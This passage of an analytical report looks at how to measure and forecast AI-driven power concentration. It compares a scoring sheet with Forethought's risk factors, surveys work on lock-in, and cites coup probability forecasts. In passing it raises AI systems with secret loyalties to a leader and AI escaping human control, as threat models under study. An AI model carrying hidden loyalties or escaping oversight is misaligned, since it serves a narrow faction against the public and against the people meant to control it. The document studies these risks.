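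Forethought offers risk factors instead of indicators: AI openly loyal to a leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful systems. The sheet reliably captures only the first. A force with secretly loyal robots might score low because many people would still appear able to refuse. Forethought also describes a group that quickly and secretly builds its own force of machines, which would never show up in the staffing of the police or army. Forecasters on the website Metaculus have considered a similar question by will_aldred (2024), on whether an AI company will be a military power five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In a copy from November 2025, they put the chance at 6 per cent.

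Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, name five ways concentrated power could become permanent. Two overlap with the replacement of enforcers, namely a leader who no longer needs a ruling coalition and a population whose labour and cooperation nobody needs. The other three are a lead that no rival can challenge, values fixed in AI systems, and a society's dependence on those systems. Even a score of 3 for every enforcement role would not show whether those three are present.

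Intelligence analysts have a tested method for building lists of warning signs, known as indications and warning. They write down in advance the steps an adversary would have to take, then watch for them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies this method to AI systems escaping human control. That is a different danger, but the method would also suit a ruler replacing his police with machines.

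There are fewer forecasts than lists of warning signs. Tom Davidson of Forethought put the likelihood of AI-enabled coups at about 10 per cent over the next 30 years, according to Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. That is about 0.35 per cent a year if the risk is constant. His estimate is one researcher's judgement about seizures of power, so it can't replace the invented 5 per cent, which also covers rulers already in office who make themselves impossible to remove. Longview Philanthropy says it has no detailed forecasts of how power might become concentrated. The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* lists a grant to Formation Research for a model to forecast the probability of different kinds of lock-in, and another for an index of how AI concentrates power under every type of government.
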